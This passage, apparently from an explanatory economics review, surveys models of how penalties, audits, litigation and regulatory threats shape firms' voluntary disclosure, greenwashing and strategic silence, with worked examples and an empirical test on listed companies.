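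Their formula for the firm's value also leaves out the penalties the firm can expect to pay. For the firm in the table, these penalties fall from 0.025 to 0.005, in units of u − d, as θ rises from 0.5 to 0.95. A firm could therefore gain slightly from a system that investors can see, because it would less often be tempted to greenwash, but the cost of installing the system could easily outweigh this gain. The model also omits the ordinary benefits of these systems, such as better internal control and easier compliance with the law.

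Lyon and Maxwell find some support in a 2000 study by Delmas, who found that many US firms declined to adopt ISO 14001 because they wanted to limit public access to internal information about their environmental performance. The worry in the model is slightly different, because there the firm loses if others know it has the information, even if they can't see it.

### Choosing not to look

Lyon and Maxwell hold θ fixed, but if the manager can decide in secret whether to investigate, the threat of an audit also affects that decision. For example, suppose the weaker firm has r and θ both at 0.5, with values again scaled so that u = 1 and d = 0. Its manager knows that one activity succeeded and is deciding whether to check the other.

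With no penalty, the firm is worth 1.33 if the manager does not check. If he does check, half the time he finds a success, which raises the value to 2, and otherwise he hides the failure and the value stays at 1.33, so checking adds 0.33 on average. The gain falls to 0.21 when η is 0.25 and to 0.10 when η is 0.4. It is zero once η reaches 0.5, because investors then expect full disclosure and value a lone success at 1.5, which is also the average result of checking, since that leads to 2 or 1 with equal probability. Any cost of checking would then deter him, and he could go on advertising the success he knows about without an audit finding that he had concealed anything.

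A manager who knows nothing about the firm's record still gains by investigating, since he may find a success to announce. The incentive not to investigate therefore applies to inquiries that might undermine good news. For example, a cruise line would still measure what its new treatment plants achieved, but it might not examine the effects of its fuel.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, reach a similar conclusion about legal duties to disclose. In their model, each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product causes. If disclosure is voluntary, firms hide bad results and, as in Dye's model, consumers also suspect firms that have not investigated. If disclosure is compulsory and everyone obeys, consumers know that a silent firm has not investigated, and they treat its product as average. The duty therefore makes investigating less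 profitable, and fewer firms do it. Polinsky and Shavell show that either regime can be better for society. Compulsory disclosure makes the firms that have investigated reveal more, but some of the firms that no longer investigate would have found and published good news.

### Enforcement that discourages testing

Polinsky and Shavell assume that firms obey the duty to disclose. In *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018) ask what happens when an agency has to catch firms that don't. Their main example is clinical trials. In 2004 Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx after a trial linked long-term use to heart attacks and strokes, and it later emerged that the company had failed to warn of the dangers earlier. US law has since required companies to report basic trial results, with fines of up to $10,000 a day.

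In the model, a firm sells a product that is either good or harmful. It can pay for a test, which either reveals the truth or is inconclusive. The law requires it to publish what it learns, but it can hide a bad result and pretend to know nothing. Whenever a firm reports nothing, the agency inspects its product. If the product is harmful, the inspection reveals this with probability ρ, and also reveals whether the firm knew. A firm that knew pays a fine, F.

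This agency inspects silent firms, whereas Lyon and Maxwell's activist investigates only firms that publicize good news. A firm that knows bad news can therefore be fined for staying silent, but a firm that never ran the test cannot.

A firm with a bad result earns nothing if it publishes. If it conceals the result, it escapes detection with probability 1−ρ and earns π, the profit it can make from buyers who have heard no bad news. It discloses only if the fine is at least

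F = π(1−ρ)/ρ.

A large enough fine therefore stops concealment at any detection rate. But π depends on the inspections. Buyers know the agency is looking for harmful products, so when it finds nothing, they trust the product more. Dahm and colleagues call this the confidence effect.

Stricter enforcement then discourages testing in two ways. A firm that would hide a bad result expects to pay more in fines if it tests, and a firm that skips the test can sell more easily. Once the fine is high enough to stop concealment, raising it further has no effect because nobody pays it. Raising the detection rate still discourages testing if profits rise more than proportionally with buyers' trust. If profits rise only in proportion to trust, firms that must publish everything gain nothing by testing, which is also why the manager in the earlier example stopped checking.

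The confidence effect can reverse the standard result about crime that a higher chance of detection allows a lower fine. In one of Dahm and colleagues' examples, profits rise with the cube of buyers' trust. On their formula, raising the detection rate from 50% to 80% in this example raises the fine needed for full disclosure from 3.7% to 4.3% of the profit on a product known to be good. The fine has to rise because concealment becomes more profitable for the firms that escape detection.

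To find the best policy, they work through an example with two markets under one enforcement regime. Each firm's product has a 40% chance of being good, and each firm can run a free test that works 60% of the time. Welfare is profits plus buyers' benefits, less harm and the cost of inspections. (The figure for no enforcement adds up the results for the two markets.)

| Detection rate | Fine | What the firms do | Welfare |
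|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Both test and hide bad results | 1,202 |
| 9% | Very large | Both test and publish everything | 1,161 |
| About a third | 990 | Both test; only the second hides bad results | 1,227 |
| 36% | 1,000 | The first tests and publishes everything; the second stops testing | 933 |
| 63% | 300 | Neither tests | 1,208 |

The best of these policies allows some concealment. A slightly stricter one would stop the second firm from hiding bad results, but it would also make that firm's customer willing to buy without evidence. The firm would then have no reason to test, and the customer would sometimes buy a product that does great harm. That harm would make the stricter policy worse even if the extra inspections were free.

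Dahm and colleagues chose these numbers to show that imperfect enforcement can be the best policy. They report that enforcement often improved welfare in the examples they explored, but they don't estimate how strong the effect on testing is in any real industry. Even in this example, the best policy improves on no enforcement by only 2%.

### When a duty to publish needs a duty to measure

A duty to measure would remove the problem if regulators could enforce it perfectly. Polinsky and Shavell note that compulsory disclosure would then be clearly desirable, because it could not reduce what firms find out. Whether the duty is worthwhile depends partly on what people would do with the results. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes information that can raise the value of a thing from mere foreknowledge. He concludes that voluntary disclosure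 gives people too much incentive to investigate, so less investigation is not always a loss.

In the Lyon-Maxwell model, all information is foreknowledge, so society loses nothing if the manager doesn't look. A drug trial is different because a bad result can stop people from taking the drug. The case for a duty to measure is strongest when the information can affect people's choices in this way, the firm can easily avoid learning it, and outsiders cannot tell whether the firm has looked. Untested drugs and safety evaluations that an AI developer decides not to run both fit this description.

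Existing duties to test products are narrow. According to Polinsky and Shavell, US rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider. The makers need not test them with a heavier rider or test how long the cables last. Mattress makers must test their products' resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not the toxicity of the smoke. Regulators can demand only the tests they think of, and they know less about the product than its maker does.

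A firm that designs its own test can also choose how much the test reveals. Shishkin (2023), in *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure*, studies someone who picks a test to persuade an audience and can pretend that it produced no evidence. When tests often fail to produce evidence, that person's best choice is a pass/fail test, which shows only whether quality is above or below a threshold. If a rule required a test but didn't specify what kind, firms might choose a pass/fail test.

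Dahm and colleagues suggest fining firms that fail to investigate as well as those that conceal, but leave the analysis to future work. They also point out that drug companies already neglect some of the trials regulators require after approval. Another option is to let firms prove that they know nothing. In an earlier paper, the same three economists found that a voluntary database of results can do this and so restore unravelling, whereas a register that only reveals which trials took place does not end selective reporting. However, Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, finds conditions under which both the tester and the person relying on the tests do better when testing is hidden.

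Environmental regulators have faced this problem with firms' audits of their own compliance. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, report a common view that firms audit themselves too little because they fear others will use the findings against them. They propose making fines depend on how hard a firm investigated, so that firms no longer save money by staying ignorant. The EPA's Audit Policy offers a milder incentive by reducing penalties for firms that voluntarily find, promptly disclose and correct their own violations.

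Under strict liability, a firm pays for harm whether or not it was careless. This makes ignorance less attractive without requiring any particular test. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, such a firm wants to know how large the harm is so that it can set its price, but it may still investigate less than would be best for society.

The US rule on conflict minerals requires companies both to inquire into the origin of certain minerals in their products and to publish what they find. Some must then carry out a fuller investigation, known as due diligence. Many report that they do not know where the minerals came from. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed samples of the filings. GAO (2016) estimated that 67% of the companies that performed due diligence for 2015 could not confirm the source. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* report on the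 2022 filings found that 53% could not determine whether the minerals came from the countries that the rule covers. Its *Conflict Minerals* review for 2023 found that 62% could not determine the source.

Some of this ignorance is surely genuine, since smuggling makes gold in particular hard to trace. But a company that searched half-heartedly could file the same answer as one that searched hard and failed, and readers can't tell them apart from the percentages. The duty to inquire in good faith remained in force in 2026, according to Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026), although regulators were not enforcing some of the due diligence provisions.

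## What the penalty falls on: partial disclosure, silence or bad performance

The conflict minerals rule penalises a company that fails to report, whereas the activist in Lyon and Maxwell's model punishes one that reports only its good news. Other economists have modelled audiences that punish firms for looking dangerous, for concealing bad news by staying silent, or for belonging to an industry that publishes too little. What the penalty falls on matters because the same increase in pressure can make firms more open under one rule and less open under another.

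### Boycotting firms that look dangerous

*A Theory of Environmental Risk Disclosure* (Sinclair-Desgagné and Gozlan, 2001), the working paper behind their 2003 article, models a firm whose activity is either safe or dangerous and an activist who can approve or boycott it. The firm knows whether the activity is safe, but the activist knows only the odds. Before she decides, the firm publishes a report, which she can pay to study. The firm chooses the report's accuracy. An accuracy of 50% costs nothing and is no more informative than a coin toss, while perfect accuracy costs more than the firm could ever earn.

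Suppose the activist gains 10 by approving a safe activity and loses 12 by approving a dangerous one. If she thinks the chance of safety is above 55%, she approves without reading anything. The firm then has no reason to pay for a report, so even a safe firm publishes nothing useful.

If she thinks the chance of safety is lower, she will boycott the firm unless a report changes her mind. The lower she puts that chance, the more accurate the report has to be. If studying the report takes her almost no effort, it must be right at least 55% of the time when she puts the chance at 50%, and at least 64% of the time when she puts it at 40%.

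A safe firm can prove it is safe by buying a report so accurate that a dangerous firm would gain nothing by matching it. Such a report costs as much as a dangerous firm would earn from approval. If approval is worth 10 to a safe firm and 4 to a dangerous one, the safe firm keeps 6 after paying for proof. It could instead publish a cheaper report that dangerous firms also publish, and hope the activist reaches the right conclusion. If that option is worth 5.5, the safe firm prefers proof, and the activist can tell from the report's quality alone which kind of firm she is dealing with. But if approval is worth 6 to a dangerous firm, proof leaves the safe firm with only 4, so both kinds of firm publish the cheaper report.

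Firms disclose more when their prospects are worse, because a firm under suspicion can win approval only by disclosing. A firm with a good reputation stays quiet in this model because it has no need to disclose, whereas in Lyon and Maxwell's model it stays quiet because of the threat of an audit.

Lyon and Maxwell summarize the older model as showing that suspicion always brings more disclosure, which is true of safe firms. But growing suspicion can push safe firms to replace the cheaper report with full proof of safety. Dangerous firms can't provide that proof, so they then stop publishing anything useful.

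Sinclair-Desgagné and Gozlan suggest that a government could get firms to report by making a complacent public more worried, instead of compelling disclosure. They also warn that subsidies for environmental reporting could backfire, because a dangerous firm might use them to match the report people expect from a safe one. Greenwash in Lyon and Maxwell's sense can't occur in this model, because the firm chooses how accurate its report is, not which facts it includes.

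### Damages for silence

Investors who bought shares at an inflated price can sometimes sue over bad news the seller withheld. Dye (2017), in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, models this threat and finds that a seller discloses less often when the damages rise or when he is more likely to be caught.

Dye's working paper, *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (2015), gives the steps. As in his 1985 model, buyers don't know whether a silent seller has any information. After the sale, a fact finder investigates every silent seller and exposes those who withheld an estimate of the asset's value with probability q. (This q is a detection rate, unlike the q in the Lyon-Maxwell payoffs.) An exposed seller pays the buyer β times the overpayment. If N is the price of an asset whose seller says nothing and P is the price it would have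 fetched with the estimate published, then withholding gains the seller, on average,

(N − P) − qβ(N − P) = (1 − qβ)(N − P).

As long as qβ is below 1, this is positive whenever N is greater than P, just as it would be without damages. The damages reduce the seller's gain but never turn it into a loss, so at any given N he makes the same choice as before.

However, the damages do raise N. Someone who buys from a silent seller gets the asset and a possible claim for compensation, so competing buyers bid the price up by what the claim is worth. When N is higher, more of the values a seller might learn fall below it, so he withholds more often.

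Suppose that assets are equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, and that half of all sellers know their asset's exact value. With no damages, buyers pay 41 when the seller says nothing, and informed sellers hide every value below that. If damages take back half of the seller's gain on average, this price and the cutoff for hiding both rise to 45, and if they take back 80%, to 48. Once expected damages exceed the gain (qβ > 1), hiding bad news loses money, and the seller publishes everything, provided that damages can't be negative. For a seller who expects to be caught one time in four, damages would have to be more than four times the overpayment. According to Dye, investors in securities cases usually recover far less than their full loss.

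A flat fine has the opposite effect. If an exposed seller pays a fixed sum F to the state, he withholds only if N − qF is greater than P. A seller whose asset is worth slightly less than N gains almost nothing by hiding its value but risks the whole fine, so he publishes. In the example, an average fine of 10 lowers the value below which sellers stay silent from 41 to 32. An average fine of 20 lowers it to 23, and one of 50 ends concealment. The price buyers pay a silent seller rises a little, because they have less reason to suspect him, but by less than the fine.

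Dye's damages differ from this fine in how they are calculated and who receives them. The next table shows how each difference affects the share of informed sellers who withhold what they know. Without a penalty, the share is 41%.

| Average penalty for withholding | Paid to the buyer | Paid to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the overpayment | 45% | 41% |
| A flat 20 | 26% | 23% |

A flat penalty reduces concealment regardless of who receives it. A proportional penalty increases concealment if buyers receive it and otherwise has no effect, until it is large enough to eliminate the whole gain.

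Lyon and Maxwell's campaign is a flat penalty that compensates nobody, since investors receive no money from bad publicity or a boycott. If anything, whoever owns the shares when the campaign begins bears the loss, so buyers have a reason to pay less for a firm with a gap in its report.

It is less clear that the penalty from a campaign is fixed. *Scrutinizing Corporate Sustainability Claims* finds that shareholders and the media react to campaigns by non-governmental organisations (NGOs), especially those that allege greenwashing on material environmental or social issues. A penalty that grew in proportion to the firm's exaggeration would change Lyon and Maxwell's results. No firm would publish a mixed record in full unless the campaign took back more than the entire gain from greenwash. Yet the firms with the best prospects could still fall silent to avoid the penalty, because announcing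 a success would add little to their already high value.

### When silence becomes good news

In Dye's model, the penalty raises what buyers will pay when a seller discloses nothing, partly because they may collect damages. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, show that litigation can also raise the value of a silent firm when investors receive nothing, because it changes what they infer from the silence.

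The manager in the model privately observes whether his firm's value is high or low, and the value can change at any time. Only good news is costly to publish. In the paper's example, engineers must examine every component of a space shuttle to show that it works, but one defective part is enough to show that it doesn't. While the firm's value is low, outside news may reveal this at any moment, and the manager may be sued if he hasn't already disclosed it.

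Without the threat of a lawsuit, investors become more doubtful the longer a firm says nothing, and its share price drifts down. Eventually the price is low enough that a firm in good condition would find it worthwhile to pay for proof. If the firm offers no proof at that point, investors conclude that it is in trouble.

Lawsuits over hidden bad news lead sound firms to publish less good news. The lawsuits give managers of failing firms a reason to disclose their problems, so investors think better of the firms that stay silent. A sound firm can then often avoid the cost of proving that it is sound, and it publishes good news only when investors severely undervalue it.

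Not every failing firm confesses. If investors expected all failing firms to confess on a particular day, they would treat any firm that kept quiet as sound. Its share price would jump, so a failing firm would do better to keep quiet. In equilibrium, once silent firms' share price has fallen to a certain level, failing firms confess just often enough to hold it there.

The risk of exposure supports a silent firm's price even before anyone confesses, because investors count the absence of a scandal in the firm's favour. Suppose failures are permanent and happen once every ten years on average, and outside news would expose a failure after an average of two and a half years. The silent firm's price then never drifts below 75% of the price of a firm known to be sound.

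Marinovic and Varas give the example of the diabetes drug Avandia. Outside researchers reported in 2007 that it carried a higher risk of heart attacks than alternative drugs. Four employees later told the US government that the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, had concealed two earlier internal studies, and in 2012 the company agreed to plead guilty and pay $3 billion in a case that included the withheld data. The concealment came to light through a study by outsiders and tips from insiders. If neither is likely, investors have no reason to find silence reassuring.

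### Threatening a whole industry

These penalties fall on a single firm for what it did or failed to do. Governments can also threaten every firm in an industry with stricter rules. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) reports that American companies disclosed more about their environmental liabilities in the early 1990s, while the Securities and Exchange Commission was threatening to regulate. The disclosures remained inadequate, and further regulation followed in 1996.

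In their model, two firms compete for one investor's money. Each firm decides how accurate its report will be before it knows its results, so it can't select the favourable ones afterwards. A regulator can force both firms to report perfectly, but will do so only if the investor gains more than the regulation costs. The firms can therefore prevent regulation by reporting just accurately enough that the investor's remaining gain would not exceed that cost.

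For example, suppose each firm has a 40% chance of returning 3 for every unit invested and otherwise returns nothing, while a safe alternative returns 1. The investor earns 1.2 on average if the reports are uninformative and 2.28 if they are perfect, so regulation is worth at most 1.08 per unit invested. Their formulas give the following outcomes if managers dislike large swings in funding.

| Cost of regulation per unit invested | What happens |
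|---|---|
| 1.08 or more | The threat is empty and neither firm needs to report anything useful |
| About 0.98 to 1.08 | Both firms report slightly better than a coin toss, with an accuracy of up to 57% |
| 0.36 to about 0.98 | One firm reports well enough to protect both |
| Below 0.36 | The regulator imposes full disclosure |

At a cost of 0.6, one firm must report with 83% accuracy, and the other need not publish anything useful. The accurate firm then wins the investor's money 43% of the time and the other firm 57%. Both do better than under regulation, but each would prefer the other to do the reporting. Suijs and Wielhouwer suggest that self-regulation may fail because firms cannot agree on which of them should report.

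Under the threat of regulation, firms usually disclose only the minimum needed to prevent it. But when investments are less risky, one firm may disclose everything while the other discloses little, and investors can be better off than under regulation because nobody pays for enforcement. The model also suggests that firms may publish voluntary reports to prevent regulation, even where researchers might otherwise attribute the reports to market forces or activists.

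### Making disclosure compulsory

A government that carries out its threat must decide how heavily to punish firms that disobey. In their 2006 working paper, Lyon and Maxwell suggest combining a legal duty with NGO audits and environmental management systems if the penalties needed for the duty are politically unacceptable.

The published model shows why those penalties would have to be so large. An activist who investigates only claims of success never penalizes a firm with two failures, but a legal duty has to make that firm publish both. If investors expect every firm to comply, they assume that a silent firm has no results yet and give each of its activities the original chance of success, r. The firm with two failures therefore gains 2r by staying silent, in units of u − d, so the expected penalty must be at least that large. For the weaker firm in the earlier examples, with r = 0.5,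 the penalty η must be at least 1, twice what an activist needs to make it publish a mixed record. For the stronger firm, with r = 0.8, it must be at least 1.6, about three times the level at which the activist makes it stay silent.

Enforcing the duty also takes more inspections. If managers learn each outcome half the time, three-quarters of firms have at least one gap in their reports even when they all obey, and any gap could hide a failure. The activist, by contrast, investigates only reports of a single success. Once greenwash has stopped, a quarter of the weaker firms publish such reports.

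In Lyon and Maxwell's model, doubling the chance of catching a firm has the same effect as doubling the punishment. Franke and Simons (2023), in *Enforcement and disclosure*, find that detection does more. In their model, the law requires firms worth less than a threshold, A, to disclose their value. The authorities are more likely to catch a firm the further it lies below the threshold, with a probability of up to q. A firm that they catch must publish its true value and pay them a fine of ρ times the amount by which investors had overvalued it. Firms obey the law if they are worth less than

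A(1 − 1/((1+ρ)q)).

When q is 0.75 and ρ is 1, the firms in the lowest third of the range below A obey. A 10% increase in the detection rate raises that share from 33% to 39%, while a 10% increase in the fine raises it to only 37%. Detection has the larger effect because an exposed firm loses its inflated share price as well as paying the fine. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, by contrast, firms lose their inflated price whether or not anyone catches them.

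The fine in this model is proportional to the overvaluation, like Dye's damages, but it induces some firms to disclose. The worst firms are so likely to be caught that they expect to lose more than they gain by hiding. Firms nearer the threshold are less likely to be caught, so they break the law by hiding.

The duty also leads better firms to disclose less. In the earlier example, values run from 0 to 100, half of all firms know theirs, and without a legal duty, informed firms publish any value above 41. Suppose the law now requires firms worth less than 30 to disclose, with q and ρ both equal to 1. Informed firms worth less than 15 obey, those between 15 and 30 illegally stay silent, and those between 30 and 46 stay silent legally. Those worth between 41 and 46 would have published without the duty, but now stay silent because investors value silent firms more highly. In Franke and Simons's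 numerical examples, stricter enforcement reduces the number of firms whose value becomes public but brings share prices closer to firms' true values on average.

### Silence before a trusting audience

All of these calculations assume that the audience draws the right conclusion when a firm says nothing. In *Silent Greenwashing*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the economist Julien Manili argues that silence misleads many consumers.

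Manili's example is a pot of yoghurt in a French supermarket that is labelled organic, with no mention of where the milk came from. French shoppers prefer local milk for ecological reasons, so a seller who used French milk would have said so. A sophisticated shopper can infer that the milk is foreign, but a naive one may still suppose that it is French. Naive shoppers also make it harder for sophisticated ones to work out which country the milk came from, because sellers using Spanish milk and sellers using New Zealand milk both have a reason to keep quiet in the hope of fooling someone. Manili adds that people tend to believe the most agreeable explanation they can justify, which leads the sophisticated shopper to settle on Spain. A seller using New Zealand milk therefore benefits from both groups' mistakes.

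The yoghurt label is greenwash by Lyon and Maxwell's definition, and an activist could investigate it. But a label that said only "yoghurt" would leave naive shoppers with the same belief about the milk, and an activist who looks only at boasts would ignore it.

A firm threatened with an audit is also more likely to stay silent if its audience is trusting. Suppose a firm's activities succeed 60% of the time and its manager learns half of the outcomes. Under a heavy penalty for greenwash, the firm publishes a mixed record in full, which is worth 1, because sceptical investors would value its silence at 0.86. If half of its investors infer nothing from silence and assume the usual 60% chance of success, the average valuation of silence rises to 1.03, and the firm does better to say nothing.

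Manili concludes that disclosure should be compulsory. He cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a switch from voluntary to mandatory labelling of genetically modified ingredients almost doubled the market share of products without such ingredients. This suggests that shoppers had not been suspicious enough when a label was missing. His claim about sophisticated shoppers is more speculative, because it requires them to reason carefully about the seller's motives and then choose the conclusion they like best.

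The final table shows what happens in each case as the penalty, or the threat of it, grows. Most of these models make no prediction about greenwash, because the firm has only one piece of news or chooses how accurate to be rather than which facts to publish.

| Model | What triggers the penalty | Who receives it | Greenwash | Silence | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon and Maxwell | Publishing a success while hiding a known failure | Nobody | Falls | Rises among firms with good prospects | Rises among firms with poor prospects |
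| Lyon and Maxwell's model with a legal duty added | Hiding any known failure | The state | Ends if the penalty is large enough | Only firms with no results stay silent, if the penalty is large enough | Universal if the penalty is large enough |
| Sinclair-Desgagné and Gozlan | Looking dangerous | Nobody | No prediction | Falls among safe firms once the activist is worried | Reports from safe firms become more accurate, but never perfect |
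| Dye | Hiding a known value by staying silent | Buyers, in proportion to their overpayment | No prediction | Rises until average damages exceed the overpayment, then falls | Falls, then becomes universal among informed sellers |
| Dye's model with a flat fine | Hiding a known value by staying silent | The state | No prediction | Falls | Rises |
| Marinovic and Varas | Outside news exposing a problem the firm has not admitted | Not investors | No prediction | Rises among sound firms, falls among failing ones | Bad news rises, good news falls |
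| Suijs and Wielhouwer | Too little disclosure by the industry as a whole | Nobody; every firm loses its discretion | No prediction | Falls for at least one firm | Usually just enough to prevent regulation |
| Franke and Simons | Hiding a value that the law says a firm must disclose | The authorities | No prediction | Falls among the worst firms, rises among better ones | Rises among the worst firms, falls among better ones |

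## Activists who choose whom to audit and sometimes accuse wrongly

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, the activist audits every report of a lone success and never errs. They adopted this fixed rule because economists disagree about what activists want. Some of the models they cite assume that activists try to do as much good for the environment as possible, and others assume that activists' aims differ somewhat from society's. The economist David Baron has argued that some activists are "intransigent" and do not behave as rational actors.

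Real campaign groups have limited budgets, so they have to choose which claims to investigate, and they can get their facts wrong.

### When an audit has to be worth its cost

The budget problem needs only a small extension, which is not in Lyon and Maxwell's paper. Suppose each audit costs the activist c, and exposing a greenwasher is worth b to it, whether in environmental progress, publicity or donations. For simplicity, an audit always finds any hidden failure, and a campaign always follows. The activist then gains from auditing a firm that reports a lone success only if the chance that the firm is hiding a failure is above c/b. If b is five times c, that chance has to be above one in five.

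Greenwash can't disappear under these conditions. If no firm greenwashed, audits would find nothing, the activist would stop auditing, and firms could greenwash safely. But if every firm with a mixed record greenwashed, the activist might audit every firm that disclosed only a single success, and a heavy penalty would then deter greenwash. In equilibrium, firms greenwash just often enough for an audit to break even.

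To find that rate, let g be the probability that a firm with a mixed record greenwashes. Honest reports of a lone success occur with probability 2rθ(1−θ), and dishonest ones with probability 2r(1−r)θ²g. An audit breaks even when there are c/(b−c) dishonest reports for every honest one, which gives

g = (c/(b−c)) · (1−θ)/((1−r)θ).

For the weaker firm from the earlier examples, with r and θ both at 0.5 and b = 5c, this is ¼ × 2, or one half. As in the earlier example of firms that randomise, one in five reports of a lone success then omits a failure, so the manager is indifferent between greenwash and full disclosure when the expected penalty, η, is 0.4. In general, for a firm choosing between these two, η settles at r(1−c/b).

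The activist's choices therefore determine η, which Lyon and Maxwell take as given. If a campaign does more damage to the firm, the activist needs fewer audits to keep η at 0.4.

| Cost of a campaign to the firm, in units of u − d | Share of lone successes audited | Chance of greenwash, given a mixed record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | All | 86% |
| 0.4 | All | 50% |
| 0.8 | Half | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | 50% |
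| 4 | 10% | 50% |

Raising the penalty reduces greenwash only until the penalty reaches 0.4. Raising it further reduces audits instead. The exception is an activist who values the damage itself, because a harsher campaign then also raises the activist's benefit, b. If b doubles to 10 times the cost of an audit, greenwash falls from 50% to 22%. Halving the cost of an audit has the same effect, so better public data would reduce greenwash by making audits cheaper, where a harsher boycott might not reduce it.

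The activist has less reason to audit the stronger firm, with r = 0.8 and θ = 0.5. Even if that firm always greenwashes a mixed record, only one in six of its lone successes hides a failure. At b = 5c the activist never audits it, so it always greenwashes a mixed record and has no reason to stay silent. Lyon and Maxwell's prediction that firms with good prospects stay silent therefore depends on an activist who is willing to audit them at a loss, or who values exposing them at more than six times the cost of an audit. At b = 10c and with a heavy penalty, the stronger firm greenwashes a mixed record about 56% of the time and otherwise says nothing.

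### What a promise to audit would change

Suppose a campaign costs the firm 2, so the activist audits 20% of the weaker firms' lone successes. If the activist could commit to auditing 25% of them, η would rise to 0.5 and the weaker firms would disclose every mixed record in full. The activist would still audit 6.25% of all firms, because fewer of them would report a lone success.

None of those audits would find anything, so an activist who values only exposures would lose c on each one and want to stop. Firms that foresaw this would not believe the promise. A funder could solve the problem by paying in advance for a fixed number of audits and having the group choose the firms by lot. A company can also make the commitment itself, as Royal Caribbean did when it agreed to publish audits of its new treatment systems.

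Activists would not want to make this promise to every firm. Once η passes about 0.53, the stronger firm hides its mixed records completely.

### The cost of a false accusation

An accusation can do damage before anyone has established whether it is true. In 2018 a writer using the name "Rota Fortunae" alleged on the investment site Seeking Alpha that Farmland Partners might have invented most of its reported earnings. The company called the claims false and misleading, but its share price fell about 40%, according to *The Role of Accounting Information in an Era of Fake News*. The same paper cites evidence that investors react as strongly to fake financial news as to real news. Both examples concern company finances, and a false claim about finances may move prices more than one about wastewater would.

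In Lyon and Maxwell's model, the firm most exposed to a wrongful accusation is one that honestly reports its only known success. Suppose a heavy penalty has already ended greenwashing, and let f be the average cost of wrongful campaigns to such a firm, again with u = 1 and d = 0.

The weaker firm is worth 1.5 − f if it reports its success and 0.67 if it stays silent, so it keeps reporting until f reaches 0.83. The stronger firm is worth 1.8 − f if it reports and 1.27 if it stays silent, so it stops reporting when f reaches 0.53. It loses less by staying silent because investors already think well of it.

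Silence can also become self-sustaining. An honest firm that stops publishing has had a success, so it raises the average quality of the silent firms, and investors value silence more. If all the stronger firms with a lone success kept quiet, silence would be worth 1.52 to each of them, and none would want to be the only one of them to publish unless f was below 0.28. The corresponding figure for the weaker firms is 0.58. When f is between 0.28 and 0.53, the stronger firms may all publish or all keep quiet, depending on what they expect of each other. A short run of wrongful campaigns could therefore cause them to stop publishing and stay silent after the campaigns end.

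### Scrutiny with an uncertain verdict

*Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* centres its model on outsiders who can make mistakes. A firm's sustainability governance, its capacity to manage its environmental and social risks, is either strong or weak. Investors can't see which, but they can see how many initiatives the firm runs internally. The more it runs, the higher the probability, x, they assign to its governance being strong.

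A strong firm chooses how much to publicise its efforts, from 0 to 1, at a cost that rises with the square of the amount. Weak firms copy it to avoid giving themselves away. In the model, the probability of scrutiny equals the amount of publicity. A strong firm passes scrutiny with probability p and a weak one with the lower probability φp. When p is below 1, stakeholders sometimes condemn a strong firm, because they may decide that its initiatives are greenwash or not what they expected.

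The firm wants investors to think it strong. Its best level of publicity is

px(1−x)²(1−φ)² / (m(1−pm)), where m = x + φ(1−x).

Publicity is close to zero when x is close to 0 or 1 and peaks in between. The next table applies the formula with φ = 1/2, so a weak firm is half as likely to pass as a strong one.

| Chance that the firm is strong, before scrutiny | Publicity if strong firms always pass | Publicity if strong firms pass 80% of the time |
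|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.082 | 0.053 |
| 40% | 0.171 | 0.094 |
| 70% | 0.124 | 0.046 |
| 90% | 0.047 | 0.008 |

Publicity peaks in the first column of results even though activists judge no strong firm wrongly there. The most trusted firms publicise little because they have little left to prove. Errors make them publicise even less. When the pass rate drops to 80%, publicity falls by more than four fifths at a trust level of 90%, compared with about a third at 10%.

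The paper explains the downturn differently, arguing that for the most trusted firms the expected harm from a bad verdict outweighs the benefit of a good one, but its own formula does not support this. If investors think a firm is 90% likely to be strong, a pass raises this to about 95% and a failure lowers it to 75%. A strong firm passes four times in five, so it ends up at 90.8% on average, slightly higher than without an audit. It holds back because the gain is too small to justify much spending on publicity. The threat itself would silence such a firm only if the firm minded a loss of reputation more than it valued an equal gain, which is quite plausible but not in the model.

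### The test on 1,512 companies

The paper tests its prediction on large listed companies between 2003 and 2022, with 17,012 yearly observations. It scores each company's internal action from 21 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it has a committee on social responsibility. Another 24 questions measure outward action, such as whether it reports on its efforts to cut greenhouse gases. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

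In the simplest comparison, which sorts companies into ten groups by internal action, disclosure rises all the way to the top group. The decline appears only after controlling for each company's disclosure the year before. In the strictest version, which also removes fixed differences between companies, disclosure peaks in the fifth group and is 0.028 lower in the tenth, a difference of less than one of the 24 questions. If that difference recurred every year, it would build up to about 0.07, or fewer than two questions.

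Because the comparison controls for the previous year, it measures how much companies add to their disclosure. Companies with the most internal action add less than companies in the middle do. Some may be hushing up their achievements, but others may already disclose so much that they have little to add.

The paper also fits a curve to the data, and the point at which disclosure starts to fall depends heavily on the controls. Disclosure peaks at an internal score of about 0.80 in the basic versions, 0.72 after removing fixed differences between companies, and 0.45 after also controlling for the previous year's disclosure. Three quarters of the observations have internal scores of 0.58 or less, so a downturn starting at 0.80 would affect only a small minority of them. In the first of the basic versions, the fitted curve rises by 0.46 before the peak and falls by only 0.03 after it.

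The paper measures reputation with a score that is 100 for a company with no public controversies. Companies with a perfect score disclose 0.026 less than companies at zero would, and their disclosure begins to fall at a lower level of internal action. The first result disappears when the paper compares each company only with itself over time. The second also disappears when the paper tests it on the whole sample with that control, but it survives when the paper analyses the two groups of companies separately. The paper suggests that controversy scores change too little within a company to reveal an effect.

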